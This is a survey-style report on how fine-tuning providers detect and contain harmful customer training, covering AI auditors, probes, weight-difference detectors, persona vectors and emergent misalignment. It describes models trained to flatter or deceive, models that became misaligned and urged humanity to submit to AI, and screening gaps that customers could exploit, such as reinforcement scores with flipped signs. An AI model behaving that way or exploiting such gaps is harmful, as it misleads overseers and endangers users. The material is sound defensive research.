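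In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) studied the effect of extra tools more systematically. They trained 56 models with hidden behaviours, such as flattering every user or inventing citations, and had an AI investigator try to identify each model's behaviour without seeing the training data. With chat alone, it succeeded 35.5% of the time. A tool meant to make the models more honest cut this to 22.3%, because the models then reported faults they didn't have and the investigator followed these false leads. Another tool gave the investigator ready-made summaries of test conversations. With these, the investigator asked the models about a third as many questions of its own, and its success rate was 30.9%, also lower than with chat alone.

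The investigator left some useful tools unused, and it never called the text-completion tool in two thirds of the runs that offered it. In other runs, it had the evidence but drew the wrong conclusion. These failures suggest that a provider should test an auditor with the exact set of tools it will have, since a tool that works well by itself may make the whole audit worse.

### Pooling ten audits, and the cost

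Results varied considerably between single audits of the same job, partly because an auditor can fixate on the few examples it happens to read. Egler and colleagues therefore ran ten audits of each job and had another auditor read all ten reports, investigate further and give the final score. With access only to the data and the two models, this method caught 49.4% of harmful jobs with no false positives, while a single audit with the same tools caught 5.6%. Pooling audits is arguably the paper's more impressive result, since it needs neither the benchmark nor the programming tool.

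This simpler kind of audit is also affordable in many cases. A single audit took about 24 turns and several minutes, and cost about $1, while the average fine-tuning job in the experiment cost $120. Ten audits and a final review would cost more than $10, which is a lot for jobs as cheap as the Canadian team's. Egler and colleagues don't give a price for an audit with every tool, but running hundreds of benchmark questions would make it take longer and cost more.

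### One false alarm in 100

With all tools, 90 of the 160 harmful audits (56.2%) scored 9 or 10. One of the 100 harmless audits scored 9, which accounts for the 1% false positive rate. Raising the threshold to 10 would have removed that false alarm, but only ten harmful audits scored 10, which is the 6.2% in the table. If one more harmless audit had scored 9, a provider that insisted on a 1% limit on false positives would have had to use the threshold of 10, and the headline result would have been 6.2%.

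The scoring was also coarse enough that a single point could change an audit's result. In one published report, the auditor found severe faults in a harmful model and gave it an 8, which counts as a miss at a threshold of 9.

One false alarm in 100 independent trials would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.03% to 5.4% (95% confidence interval). The actual uncertainty is greater because the trials were 20 audits of each of five datasets, and a dataset that looks suspicious once is likely to look suspicious again. A check that wrongly flagged 45% of all harmless datasets would still produce no false alarms on five datasets about one time in 20. The same caution applies to the pooled audits, which had no false positives on the same five datasets.

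The error could be in either direction. Egler and colleagues chose some of their harmless datasets because they were difficult, so a provider's typical customer, who wants a house style or a sorting tool, may be easier to clear.

*Localize-and-Detect* (2026) measured false alarms on a larger set of 48 harmless models, each trained on the same 1,000 harmless examples plus a few dozen from a different task. The method looks for tampering on particular tasks. In three runs it wrongly flagged one, two and one of the 48 models, an average of 2.8%. It flagged the same model every time. That model had learned to use the word "record" in almost every answer to one kind of question, and the method can't distinguish such a habit from a planted bias. Repeating the test doesn't prevent this kind of false alarm, because the cause is in the data.

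### Ten harmful jobs in 100,000

Suppose that the 1% is exactly right, and that customers submit 100,000 fine-tuning jobs of which 10 are harmful. The auditor would flag about 6 of the harmful jobs and about 1,000 of the 99,990 harmless ones. The share of flagged jobs that are really harmful is

$$\frac{0.562\times 10}{0.562\times 10+0.01\times 99{,}990}\approx\frac{5.6}{1{,}005.5}\approx 0.56\%$$

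or roughly one in 180. The number of harmful jobs is invented, because no provider has published a real one, and the answer depends heavily on it. If one job in 100 were harmful, 36% of the flags would be right. The false positive rate matters just as much. Over the range from 0.03% to 5.4%, the number of harmless jobs flagged would run from about 25 to about 5,400.

If 10 in 100,000 jobs are harmful, the false positive rate would have to be about 0.006%, or one in 18,000, for half of the flags to be right. Demonstrating a rate that low would take more than 50,000 audits of harmless jobs without a false alarm. An academic team is unlikely to manage that, but a large provider could come closer by running the auditor on past jobs from customers it knows well.

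The auditor's flags are wrong 179 times out of 180, so a company could not sensibly reject customers based on them alone. It could realistically use the auditor to narrow 100,000 jobs to about 1,000 for people to examine. At an hour per job, this would take one person about six months, which a business with 100,000 fine-tuning jobs could afford.

Accuracy is the bigger problem. If the human reviewers wrongly upheld 5% of the harmless flags, they would turn away about 50 honest customers to stop at most 6 harmful jobs. For most of the flags they upheld to be correct, they would have to uphold fewer than 6 of the 1,000 harmless ones and recognise nearly all the harmful ones. Long runs of harmless jobs would also make it hard for them to stay alert.

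The reviewers would have some advantages over the auditor. The auditor's report gives them findings to check, such as a dangerous request that the original model refuses and the fine-tuned one answers, which they can retest in minutes. They can also ask someone who knows the field whether a dataset makes sense, and they can vet the customer by asking what the model is for and looking at the account's history. A protein dataset from a university laboratory is less worrying than the same file from a new account with no stated purpose.

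Instead of rejecting a model, the provider can send it back with advice on restoring its refusals if the auditor has found accidental damage, or let it run under closer monitoring if the evidence is unclear. Human review intrudes on privacy, since people would read confidential training data from about 1,000 customers who had done nothing wrong. It would also miss the four or so harmful jobs that the auditor never flagged.

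### Monitors that read a model's internal activity

Watching a doubtful model in use requires a monitor that can recognise harmful requests even when ordinary filters can't. In *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks*, Youstra, Mahfoud and colleagues (2025) built one that uses the model's activations, the numbers the model computes at each layer as it processes text, instead of the request's wording. The monitor is a probe, a very simple classifier that converts a weighted sum of one layer's activations into a probability that the request is harmful. It adds almost no computation to running the model.

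The team fine-tuned Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1 70B on six harmless datasets and seven harmful ones, then trained a single probe on activations from several of the resulting models. The probe correctly classified every new test request for the four harmful models it was trained on, and between 96.8% and 99.5% of requests for the three it was not trained on. OpenAI's moderation tool recognised at most 0.2% of the harmful requests to any of the seven models. An ordinary language model that was told exactly what to look for did well on most of the seven, but got fewer than half of the requests right for the model on which it did worst.

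These figures can't be compared with the auditor's, because they describe single requests and the auditor's describe whole fine-tuning jobs. On the harmless models, the probe was wrong up to 0.4% of the time. If all those errors were false alarms, a chatbot that answered a million harmless requests would set off up to 4,000 of them. A provider could handle this by acting only when one customer's model triggers many alarms.

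The seven harmful datasets all belonged to one broad family, and the probe generalised poorly until its training included some examples from that family. Youstra and colleagues did not test the probe against customers who try to evade it.

Probes trained to distinguish a harmful fine-tuned model from the original can learn to detect fine-tuning rather than harm. Soopal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Sandbagging Detection Under Adaptive Attack*, found that such probes also flagged 99% of examples from harmless fine-tuned models. Youstra and colleagues included harmless fine-tuned models in their probe's training data, which is the natural way to guard against this mistake.

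### Comparing the model before and after training

Other methods published in 2026 try to judge the model before the customer can use it. *CANARY* (Parekh, 2026) ran 10 to 30 ordinary prompts through the original and fine-tuned models and measured how far the activations had moved. Much of this movement reflects a change in writing style, so the method filters that out and adds up the rest. Parekh's training sets mixed harmful medical advice with sound advice. CANARY separated the contaminated models from clean ones perfectly (AUROC 1.000), even when only 1% of the examples were harmful. Training on a harmless legal persona produced no signal.

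However, the main experiments used a model with half a billion weights, and the largest model tested had two billion, which is tiny by current standards. The suggested threshold also allows a false positive rate of up to 2.5%, which could wrongly flag 2,500 honest customers in the example of 100,000 jobs.

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates*, dispensed with prompts altogether. Their method, TRACE, looks only at $\Delta W$, the change in the weights. They first train small sets of reference models, some on harmful answers and others on refusals or useful tasks, and average the weight changes in each group to get a typical harmful change $\mu_C$ and a typical harmless one $\mu_N$. For a new model, they find the amounts $\gamma_C$ and $\gamma_N$ (neither below zero) that make $\gamma_C\mu_C+\gamma_N\mu_N$ as close as possible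 to $\Delta W$. The risk score is the harmful part as a share of the total:

$$s_H=\frac{\gamma_C}{\gamma_C+\gamma_N}$$

On four open-weight models with seven or eight billion weights each, TRACE achieved AUROCs between 0.91 and 1.00. When only 5% of the training examples were harmful, its AUROC was still 0.995. The team also trained pairs of models on the same harmful questions, giving one model harmful answers and the other refusals. The refusing models scored much lower, so TRACE responds to what a model learns to do rather than to the topic of the data. The Microsoft customer with the violence classifier needed a check that makes this distinction. The provider can also use TRACE without reading the customer's data.

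TRACE detects only the kinds of harm in its reference set. On models that misbehave only under special conditions, its AUROC was 0.232, which is worse than guessing because it usually rated the harmful models as safer than the harmless ones. Adding references of that kind raised the AUROC to 0.721. Bao and colleagues tested TRACE only on supervised fine-tuning, so its performance on reinforcement fine-tuning is unknown.

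Bao and colleagues also retested two earlier methods on their own models. CANARY's AUROCs were only 0.66 to 0.73. The method in *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025), which looks for unusual patterns in the weight changes without any reference models, scored 0.57 to 0.66. These results may understate how well both methods work, because the team had to adapt them to its set-up and was promoting a competing method. Still, CANARY's fall from 1.000 to about 0.7 on a different set of models is a reason to distrust any detector, including TRACE, that only its inventors have tested.

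### Models that report what they have learned

Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, had fine-tuned models describe their own training. They used several hundred models with known implanted behaviours to train an add-on, a small set of extra weights that makes a model state what it has learned when asked. A provider could train one add-on for each base model and attach it to every customer's version at little expense.

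The team tried this on nine models fine-tuned to be covertly harmful in ways that checks on the data can miss. It tested each model five times, and the add-on made five guesses about the model's behaviour each time. The guesses included the right answer in 57.8% of the tests, and in at least one test for seven of the nine models. The 57.8% rate is close to the auditor's 56.2%, but it comes without a figure for false positives, which Shenoy and colleagues say are common. When a model has none of the behaviours that the add-on can recognise, the add-on tends to report behaviours that the model doesn't have. *Symmetry Defeats Auditing* (2026) then showed that a harmful fine-tuned model can be hidden from the add-on.

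Egler and colleagues expect their auditor to improve if it gains access to a model's internals, but the evidence from AuditBench is mixed. Tools that read or alter activations raised the investigator's success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on one of the easier groups of models, but lowered it by almost four points on the groups trained most thoroughly against confessing. The introspection add-on did better, succeeding on 59% of all 56 models. That is only slightly above the 58.0% that Sheshadri and colleagues report for their own best tool, which generates a wide variety of prompts and needs no access to the internals. Since all 56 models contain a hidden behavior, neither result shows how often such an auditor would accuse an honest customer.

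## Narrow training data that change a model broadly

Emergent misalignment is a side effect of fine-tuning in which a model trained on one narrow kind of flawed answer starts to behave badly on unrelated questions. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 by fine-tuning models on computer code with security holes, and published their work in *Nature* in January 2026. The effect goes further than the one Qi and colleagues measured in 2023, in which fine-tuned models stopped refusing harmful requests. An emergently misaligned model may give harmful advice in response to an innocent question.

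This effect makes data screening harder, because the examples may have only a modest flaw in one subject. Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) report in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* that experts in a pre-registered survey failed to predict it.

### The same code with and without a reason

Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python help, each paired with a reply containing a security hole that the user had not asked for and was not warned about. According to Nature Asia's Japanese press summary of the journal version, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a set of unrelated questions, compared with 0% for the original GPT-4o. Some answers recommended that humanity submit to AI, and others gave violent advice. The team found the effect in other models too,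 including Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the 20% figure comes from eight questions that the original team selected afterwards because they produced interesting behaviour. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6%.

Betley and colleagues also trained models on two comparison sets, which Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) describe in *Conditional misalignment*. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other, the educational set, kept the same insecure replies but changed the requests so that the user asked for vulnerable code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class. Neither set made the model broadly misaligned. The team's explanation was that an assistant can supply insecure code on request without bad intentions, but one that gives it to a user without telling them probably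 has some.

A content screen that scores only the replies can't distinguish the harmful set from the educational one, because the replies are identical. It must pass or reject both, and rejecting both would turn away a computer security teacher. A better screen would evaluate each reply together with its request, including what sort of assistant would answer that way.

However, the educational set is no longer a completely clean comparison. When Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on it, the model did well on the usual questions but gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when the questions resembled the training prompts. GPT-4o stayed below 0.5% in a similar test. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) elicited a small amount of misalignment from models trained on the educational set just by mentioning a cybersecurity class.

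### Which models it happens to

Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, then trained each of 12 open-weight models twice on the insecure code, using different random seeds. Only two, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, became misaligned both times. These were among the largest models tested, with 671 billion and 235 billion weights. The effect grew with size across all the models (a correlation of 0.67).

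Smaller models can still become broadly misaligned, because other kinds of data affect them more than insecure code does. In *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025), a Qwen model with seven billion weights gave misaligned answers 4.0% of the time after training on insecure code. After training on subtly bad legal, medical or security advice, the rate was between 19.8% and 26.3%.

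These rates are as hard to measure as the loss of refusals. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that the rates change substantially when a different judge scores the same answers, and that the usual measure doesn't separate misalignment from a general loss of ability. But the gap between models trained on insecure and secure code has held up in the models that show the effect.

### The features OpenAI found inside GPT-4o

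In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for what had changed inside the model. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activations down into a small number of active "features". Each feature is a direction in activation space, and many correspond to an idea a person can recognise. This autoencoder had 2.1 million features.

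The team ran 44 test questions through GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning on bad data, and ranked the features by how much their average activity had risen. It then tested the top 1,000 by steering, which means adding or subtracting a feature's direction in the activations while the model runs. Ten features stood out because adding them made the original model misbehave and subtracting them made the fine-tuned models behave better. The team read the text that most activated each of the ten to find out what it represented.

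The strongest feature responded to speech by morally questionable characters, and the team named it "toxic persona". Several others responded to sarcasm or joke advice. This suggests an explanation for the whole effect. A model learns to imitate many characters from its original training text, and bad characters are more likely to give bad answers. Fine-tuning on bad answers therefore strengthens the model's tendency to imitate such characters, who also give bad answers on other subjects.

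Later work supports much of this account. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open-weight models, and steering with a single feature produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that fine-tuning also weakens some features, and that reactivating them can improve a misaligned model. Researchers still disagree about the cause, and some put more weight on the intentions implied by the data or on the training process.

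The most useful result for providers is that the toxic persona feature can serve as an early warning of misalignment. Wang and colleagues trained models on 6,000 examples with varying shares of bad data. Ordinary tests first showed misalignment when 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. The feature became noticeably more active at 5% bad data, when the misalignment score was still zero.

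Those zeros may have been misleading. Dubiński and colleagues found that GPT-4o trained on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary conversation gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. But when the prompt asked for an answer formatted like code, a model trained on 20% insecure code gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time, and a model trained on 5% still gave some. The feature may therefore have been detecting a problem that the standard questions missed. Neither study shows how often monitoring the feature would flag honest customers.

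### How little retraining it takes, and whether it lasts

Wang and colleagues also found that a small amount of corrective training nearly eliminated the misalignment they measured. Training the misaligned GPT-4o on about 120 examples of secure code reduced its misalignment score to 0.1%, and they attribute the remainder to one ambiguous answer. Training it on correct health advice, which is unrelated to code, reduced the score to 0.5%.

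*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) casts doubt on such fast recoveries. Its experiments at first showed the same near-instant improvement, but differences in the length of the training answers explained most of it. *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026) reports that a round of harmless training lowered the misalignment score of image-reading agents only from 70.7 to 40.8.

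Dubiński and colleagues trained a misaligned GPT-4o on up to 10,000 helpful and harmless examples. It then passed the usual test, but still gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time when the prompt looked like a coding task, compared with zero for the original model. A provider could reasonably offer corrective training to an honest customer, but should test the repaired model with prompts that resemble the customer's data.

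### Persona vectors

In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Runjin Chen and colleagues proposed a simpler tool that requires no autoencoder. A persona vector is a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a named trait, such as evil, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) or a tendency to make things up.

Kaczér and colleagues set out the calculation for "evil". The model answers each of a set of questions under two instructions, one telling it to be evil and the other to be helpful. A second model discards the cases in which either instruction failed to work. For each remaining question $i$, the activations at one layer are averaged over the words of the evil answer to give $h_i^+$, and over the words of the helpful answer to give $h_i^-$. The persona vector $e$ is the average difference over $N$ questions:

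$$e=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h_i^{+}-h_i^{-}\right)$$

Both answers concern the same question, so the subject matter largely cancels out and the trait remains.

A provider can then score a customer's examples before any training takes place. The original model reads the customer's reply to request $i$, and the provider averages its activations over that reply to get $\bar h_i$. It subtracts a reference point $r_i$, the activations for the reply that the model would have given by itself, and measures how far the difference points along the persona vector:

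$$s_i=\frac{(\bar h_i-r_i)\cdot e}{\lVert e\rVert}$$

A positive score means the customer's reply shows more of the trait than the model's own reply would. A high average score over all the examples is a warning about the whole dataset.

Generating the model's own reply to every request in a large file takes a lot of compute. *DataShield* (2026) avoids this by using the activations at the last word of the request as the reference point. It scores examples for compliance instead of evil, to find harmless-looking data that weaken refusals. Training on the 1,000 highest-scoring examples made two small models much easier to misuse, while training on the 1,000 lowest-scoring ones preserved their safety.

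### What the vectors catch and what they miss

Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *Knowingly Wrong*, compared persona vectors with text filters on data that were false but contained nothing harmful. When they trained Qwen3.6-27B on wrong answers to school mathematics problems, the share of misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose from 4% when the training answers were slightly wrong to over 60% when they were most wrong.

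They then tried something closer to an honest customer's update, changing one fact about a recent event at a time. Llama Guard, a safety filter from Meta, flagged at most 2.2% of the examples in any of the false datasets, and GPT-4o, used as a judge, flagged at most 1.2%. Both filters flagged 76% to 99% of the examples of openly harmful medical and financial advice. The persona vectors, however, gave the false facts higher scores than matching true ones for making things up, dishonesty and manipulativeness.

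The vectors could not predict how much misalignment the data would cause. The team generated two sets of answers for each false fact, one from a model instructed to assert it and the other from a model given a coherent story in which it was true. The story version caused less misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts, but the two versions had similar persona scores. The difference seems to depend on whether the fine-tuned model comes to represent the false fact internally as true. Models that stated the false fact while still internally representing the old one as true were the most misaligned.

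This could cause false alarms as well as misses. A company that teaches a model about a changed rule or a new chief executive also contradicts what the model learned in its original training, and a vector that detects falsehood might flag the update. The team did not test facts from after that training, so it is unclear how often such false alarms would occur.

### Forecasting damage from the data

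Predicting how a fine-tuned model will behave would be more useful than measuring how false or evil its training data look. *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested such predictions on 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 kinds of failure. Leading AI models did poorly when simply asked to predict the outcome, with AUROCs between 0.48 and 0.65. The team did better by having an AI auditor read the data and rate how consistently and how broadly they encouraged bad behaviour. A simple statistical model combined those ratings with how common each failure was and how prone the original model was to it. Its AUROC was 0.80 on stronger models and datasets that were not used to fit it.

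On a test with equal numbers of damaging and harmless cases, the forecaster was right 69.7% of the time. That is too inaccurate for rejecting customers, but it could help a provider decide which finished models to test more thoroughly. The forecasts also helped identify individual bad examples in UltraChat, a public collection of conversations that had passed OpenAI's fine-tuning filter. Removing them reduced misalignment on multiple-choice questions, but in simulated conversations with GPT-4.1 the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

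*From Data to Behavior* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tried to predict subtler effects. One harmless-looking dataset raised a model's preference for Ronald Reagan from 9.4% to 98.4%, but keyword searches and a GPT-4o reader found nothing suspicious in it. The paper's method, which adds the data's average activations to the not-yet-fine-tuned model, predicted a rise to only 22.0%. It also predicted that the preference for New York City would rise, but that preference collapsed.

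### Protecting the model during training

A provider can change the training run so that suspicious data do less harm, rather than reject the data. Kaczér and colleagues compared several such changes that would suit a fine-tuning service.

One approach adds a penalty when the model's word probabilities drift from those of the original. Another, preventive steering, adds the "evil" persona vector to the activations during training, replacing $h$ with $h+\alpha e$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. Because the vector already supplies the trait, training shifts the weights less towards it, and the provider removes the vector afterwards. Inoculation works similarly but uses words, telling the model during training that it is an evil assistant. The last approach mixes in safe examples, chosen either at random or because misaligned models assign them much lower probability than the original model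 does.

The table shows how often the models gave misaligned answers, averaged over four harmful datasets, and how well they learned three harmless tasks. The arithmetic task swaps the meanings of symbols such as plus and minus.

| Protection | Misaligned answers | Swapped arithmetic | Questions in Faroese | Mathematics (reinforcement) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 30.0% | 41.6% | 90.7% |
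| Penalty for drifting | 1.6% | 0% | 44.6% | 87.7% |
| Preventive steering | 0.8% | 34.9% | 48.8% | 38.3% |
| Inoculation | 11.5% | 34.6% | 43.0% | 91.0% |
| 5% random safe examples | 2.2% | 28.5% | 40.9% | 91.3% |
| 5% chosen safe examples | 1.0% | 36.1% | 40.3% | Not tested |

The drift penalty prevented the model from learning the swapped arithmetic, presumably because that task requires a large change to the original model. Preventive steering worked very well in supervised training but failed badly in reinforcement training, where the model ended up worse than it started (66.3%). Chosen safe examples offered the best balance, requiring about 5% more training and a one-time selection step. However, the models were small, and most figures come from single runs.

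Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, found another drawback of steering. It changed how often models refused harmful requests, though it barely changed their general knowledge scores. Steering against made-up answers cut the success rate of harmful requests to a Llama model from 61.0% to 22.0%, while steering against sycophancy raised it from 8.2% to 11.9%. The two starting rates differ because the training data differ. Steering also left much of the unwanted trait in place, so a provider can't assume that it worked just because the model remains capable.

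Another option is to stop training early. Schreiber and Goldstein found that models usually learned to write insecure code before they became broadly misaligned. By choosing an earlier saved copy, they avoided measurable misalignment while keeping an average of 93% of the task performance. But they found the safe stopping point by comparing each model with a version trained on secure code, which a provider would not normally have. They could not obtain intermediate copies of GPT-4o, so they cut its learning rate to 3% of the usual value. This removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance.

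Mixing in safe examples can leave misalignment that appears only in certain contexts, which Kaczér and colleagues' averages may not show. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a set of recipes in which 20% were poisonous, and all the poisonous ones were for fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip. They found similar hidden effects after inoculation. A provider that uses these protections during training therefore still has to test the finished model, with questions adapted to the customer's data as in the AI audit.

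## Tinker: a service where customers write the training loop and can download the result

Most of the checks described so far require the provider to have the complete training file before the job starts and the only copy of the model afterwards. Tinker, a fine-tuning service from the start-up Thinking Machines Lab, guarantees neither. According to its documentation, *Tinker*, customers write the program that controls the training and run it on their own computers. They can then download the trained weights and use them elsewhere. Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, founded Thinking Machines Lab with other OpenAI veterans.

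### Four operations

The customer's program holds the training data and the loss function, a formula that measures how far the model's output is from what the customer wants. The program can run on an ordinary computer, because the model itself sits on Tinker's processors. The program trains the model by sending four kinds of request. "Sample" has the model produce text. "Forward-backward" takes a batch of examples and works out how each trainable weight should change to reduce the loss. "Optim step" makes the change, and "save state" stores a copy. In its simplest form, one round of training is

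$$g_t=\nabla_\theta L(\theta_t;X_t),\qquad \theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\eta\,g_t$$

where $X_t$ is the batch, $L$ the loss, $\theta_t$ the trainable weights at round $t$ and $\eta$ the learning rate. Forward-backward computes the gradient $g_t$, and optim step applies it. The customer's program then decides what to send next.

Tinker uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a method that keeps the original weights unchanged and trains a much smaller set of added weights. For a block of original weights $W$, the fine-tuned model uses $W+BA$, where $B$ and $A$ are two thin tables of numbers with far fewer entries than $W$.

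The service opened with 14 open-weight models from the Qwen and Llama families and had added more than 20 by October 2026, the largest with a trillion weights, according to Thinking Machines Lab's *One Year of Tinker* (2026). Customers have used it to train models for tasks including financial judgement, hardware design and audio analysis.

### Screening without a training file

In supervised fine-tuning, Tinker receives every example, because it needs the text to compute a gradient. But it receives them one batch at a time, so it has the whole dataset only when training ends. A filter could still catch openly harmful text in a single batch. It would struggle with datasets in which no example looks harmful by itself, and OpenAI's rule against "too many examples" of bad content is hard to apply before the total is known.

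The full dataset may not exist when the job begins. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling* (2026) describes a demonstration in which the company asked its model, Inkling, to fine-tune itself to write without the letter "e". Inkling planned the job, generated the training data and the test, and ran the training through Tinker.

Reinforcement learning makes screening harder still. The model's answers come from Tinker's machines, but the customer's program can score them privately and send back only the answers and the scores. A common form of the loss is

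$$L=-\sum_i A_i\log p(a_i\mid q_i)$$

where $a_i$ is the model's answer to question $q_i$ and $A_i$ is a number derived from the customer's score. A positive $A_i$ makes the answer more likely in future, and a negative one makes it less likely. Suppose the model refuses a dangerous request once and answers it once. A developer who wants to strengthen the refusals and one who wants to remove them could send back the same two texts with opposite signs.

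A screen that checks only the text would therefore miss the difference. One that also checks the numbers might catch it, but it would have to infer the customer's scoring rule from many scored answers. In OpenAI's reinforcement fine-tuning, the customer submits the grader, so OpenAI can read the rule directly.

A provider could still screen the data by storing every batch and auditing them all when the customer asks to download the model. That record would arguably be better evidence than an uploaded file, because it would show what the model actually learned from, in order and with the scores. But it would reduce privacy, since the provider would have to keep confidential data that it might otherwise delete.

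### What remains of the five control points

| Control | What a provider can still do with this design | What Thinking Machines has published |
|---|---|---|
| Customer vetting | Everything it could do before | Open sign-up; customers declare that they are not under sanctions |
| Data screening | Check batches as they arrive, or all of them at the end | A right to review customers' content |
| Training run | Stop it | A promise to do the exact computation the customer specified |
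| Post-tuning evaluation | Test the model before download | No such test in its service terms |
| Use-time monitoring | Watch the model while it runs on Tinker | A right to review customers' use |

The provider loses the most safeguards during the training run. Kaczér and colleagues tested protections that include mixing safe examples into the customer's data and penalising drift from the original model. Either would break the promise to run exactly what the customer asked for, which is much of the reason researchers use Tinker.

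Testing a model before anyone uses it is also difficult on Tinker. OpenAI and Microsoft don't let customers use a fine-tuned model until it passes their tests. Thinking Machines Lab, which runs Tinker, lets customers query a model while it is still training, because reinforcement learning requires it. The natural time to test is when a customer asks to download the model. An audit like the one Egler and colleagues ran costs about $1, which is affordable for each download, even if not for every saved copy. For supervised jobs, LoRA would also suit TRACE, because the LoRA add-on is the change in weights that TRACE examines.

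### From a waitlist to open sign-up

Thinking Machines began by controlling who could use Tinker. BGR's *Tinker Is Thinking Machines Lab's First AI Product* reported that Tinker launched in October 2025 with a waitlist and was open only to approved users. It suggested that this vetting could help prevent abuse. WIRED also reported that the company was vetting applicants, and said it promised to add automated systems against misuse later. Early users included groups at Princeton, Stanford and Berkeley, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

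Thinking Machines Lab vetted customers by waitlist until 12 December 2025, when it announced in *Tinker* that the service was open to everybody. Its *Service Terms of Use* (2026), last revised on 10 January, now apply to ordinary customers. Customers must give accurate account details and must not hide their identity. They also confirm that they are not on a sanctions list, not owned or controlled by anyone who is, and not in an embargoed country. The terms don't commit the company to checking these declarations.

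The company has "the right (but not the obligation)" to monitor customers' use and content, by software or by hand. It can immediately suspend an account for breaking the use policy, which bans, among other things, promoting violence and anything the company considers harmful. Customers normally get 30 days to export saved models when their contract ends, but those expelled for a breach do not, so a hostile customer can lose any model they haven't already downloaded.

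Thinking Machines also promises not to use customers' content to develop or improve its technology, including by training models on it. Businesses want this promise, but on a plain reading it would also prevent the company from using past jobs to train a better misuse detector. Under the terms, the company may keep content only as long as necessary to provide the service and obey the law. It is debatable whether storing every batch for a later safety audit would qualify.

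It is unclear whether the promised automated systems now exist. In October 2026 the company listed privacy and security improvements that included single sign-on, encryption and an activity log for administrators. These protect a customer's data from outsiders but do nothing to stop a customer who intends harm. Thinking Machines Lab's earlier *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, written soon after the company released its Inkling models, says that the host of a fine-tuning service can monitor use, maintain guardrails and revoke access, but it does not describe a working check or give an error rate. The company may well do some monitoring, since companies have reasons not to publish the details.

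Outsiders will find it hard to measure how well Tinker's misuse checks work. The terms forbid using Tinker to benchmark the service, which could cover testing those checks. Thinking Machines Lab funds safety research with up to $50,000 in Tinker credits per project, but its *Safety Research Grant Program Terms & Conditions* (2026) require recipients to get the company's written approval before publishing work that uses its materials or mentions it.

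Safety research also complicates automated screening. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* invites proposals on emergent misalignment and on training meant to remove safeguards. Researchers who do this work will send Tinker the kind of data that a good detector should flag. Software can't distinguish this research from misuse using the data alone, so the company needs to know who the customer is. Open sign-up gives it less information about customers than the waitlist did.

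### Inkling and its use policy

On 15 July 2026 Thinking Machines released Inkling, its first open-weight model, and made it available for fine-tuning on Tinker the same day. Inkling handles text, images and audio and has 975 billion weights, of which it uses 41 billion at a time. The company said Inkling was not the strongest model available, open or closed. A smaller version, Inkling-Small, followed on 30 July.

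Anyone who downloads Inkling is supposed to follow Thinking Machines Lab's *Model Acceptable Use Policy* (2026), which also covers modified versions. It prohibits using the model to help create biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons capable of mass casualties, to attack critical infrastructure, or to write malicious code. Another clause concerns attempts to "circumvent, disable, or remove" the model's built-in measures. The clause also mentions prohibited conduct, so it is unclear whether it bans removing the model's refusals for any purpose, including safety research, or only for a prohibited one.

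The use policy also doesn't explain how it fits with Inkling's licence. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling Model Card* (2026) lists the licence as Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that doesn't limit what people use the material for. Even if the policy is binding, the company has no technical means of seeing a breach on someone else's computer, though it provides an e-mail address for reporting incidents.

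To test what happens when someone trains the refusals away, the company fine-tuned versions of both models to comply with harmful requests, then measured their ability to help with cyber-attacks and with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It concluded that these versions offered no new help and remained comparable to existing open-weight models. Four outside organisations also tested the models, and none found that they meaningfully added to the risk from existing open-weight models.

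The fine-tuning result is reassuring about Inkling's skills but provides little evidence about its safeguards. Thinking Machines published no scores for the altered versions and did not say how much training they took. The company accepts that refusals are not a durable safeguard in an open-weight model. It also did not report how training on ordinary customer data affects refusals, and the grant announcement lists their accidental loss among the problems the company wants others to study.

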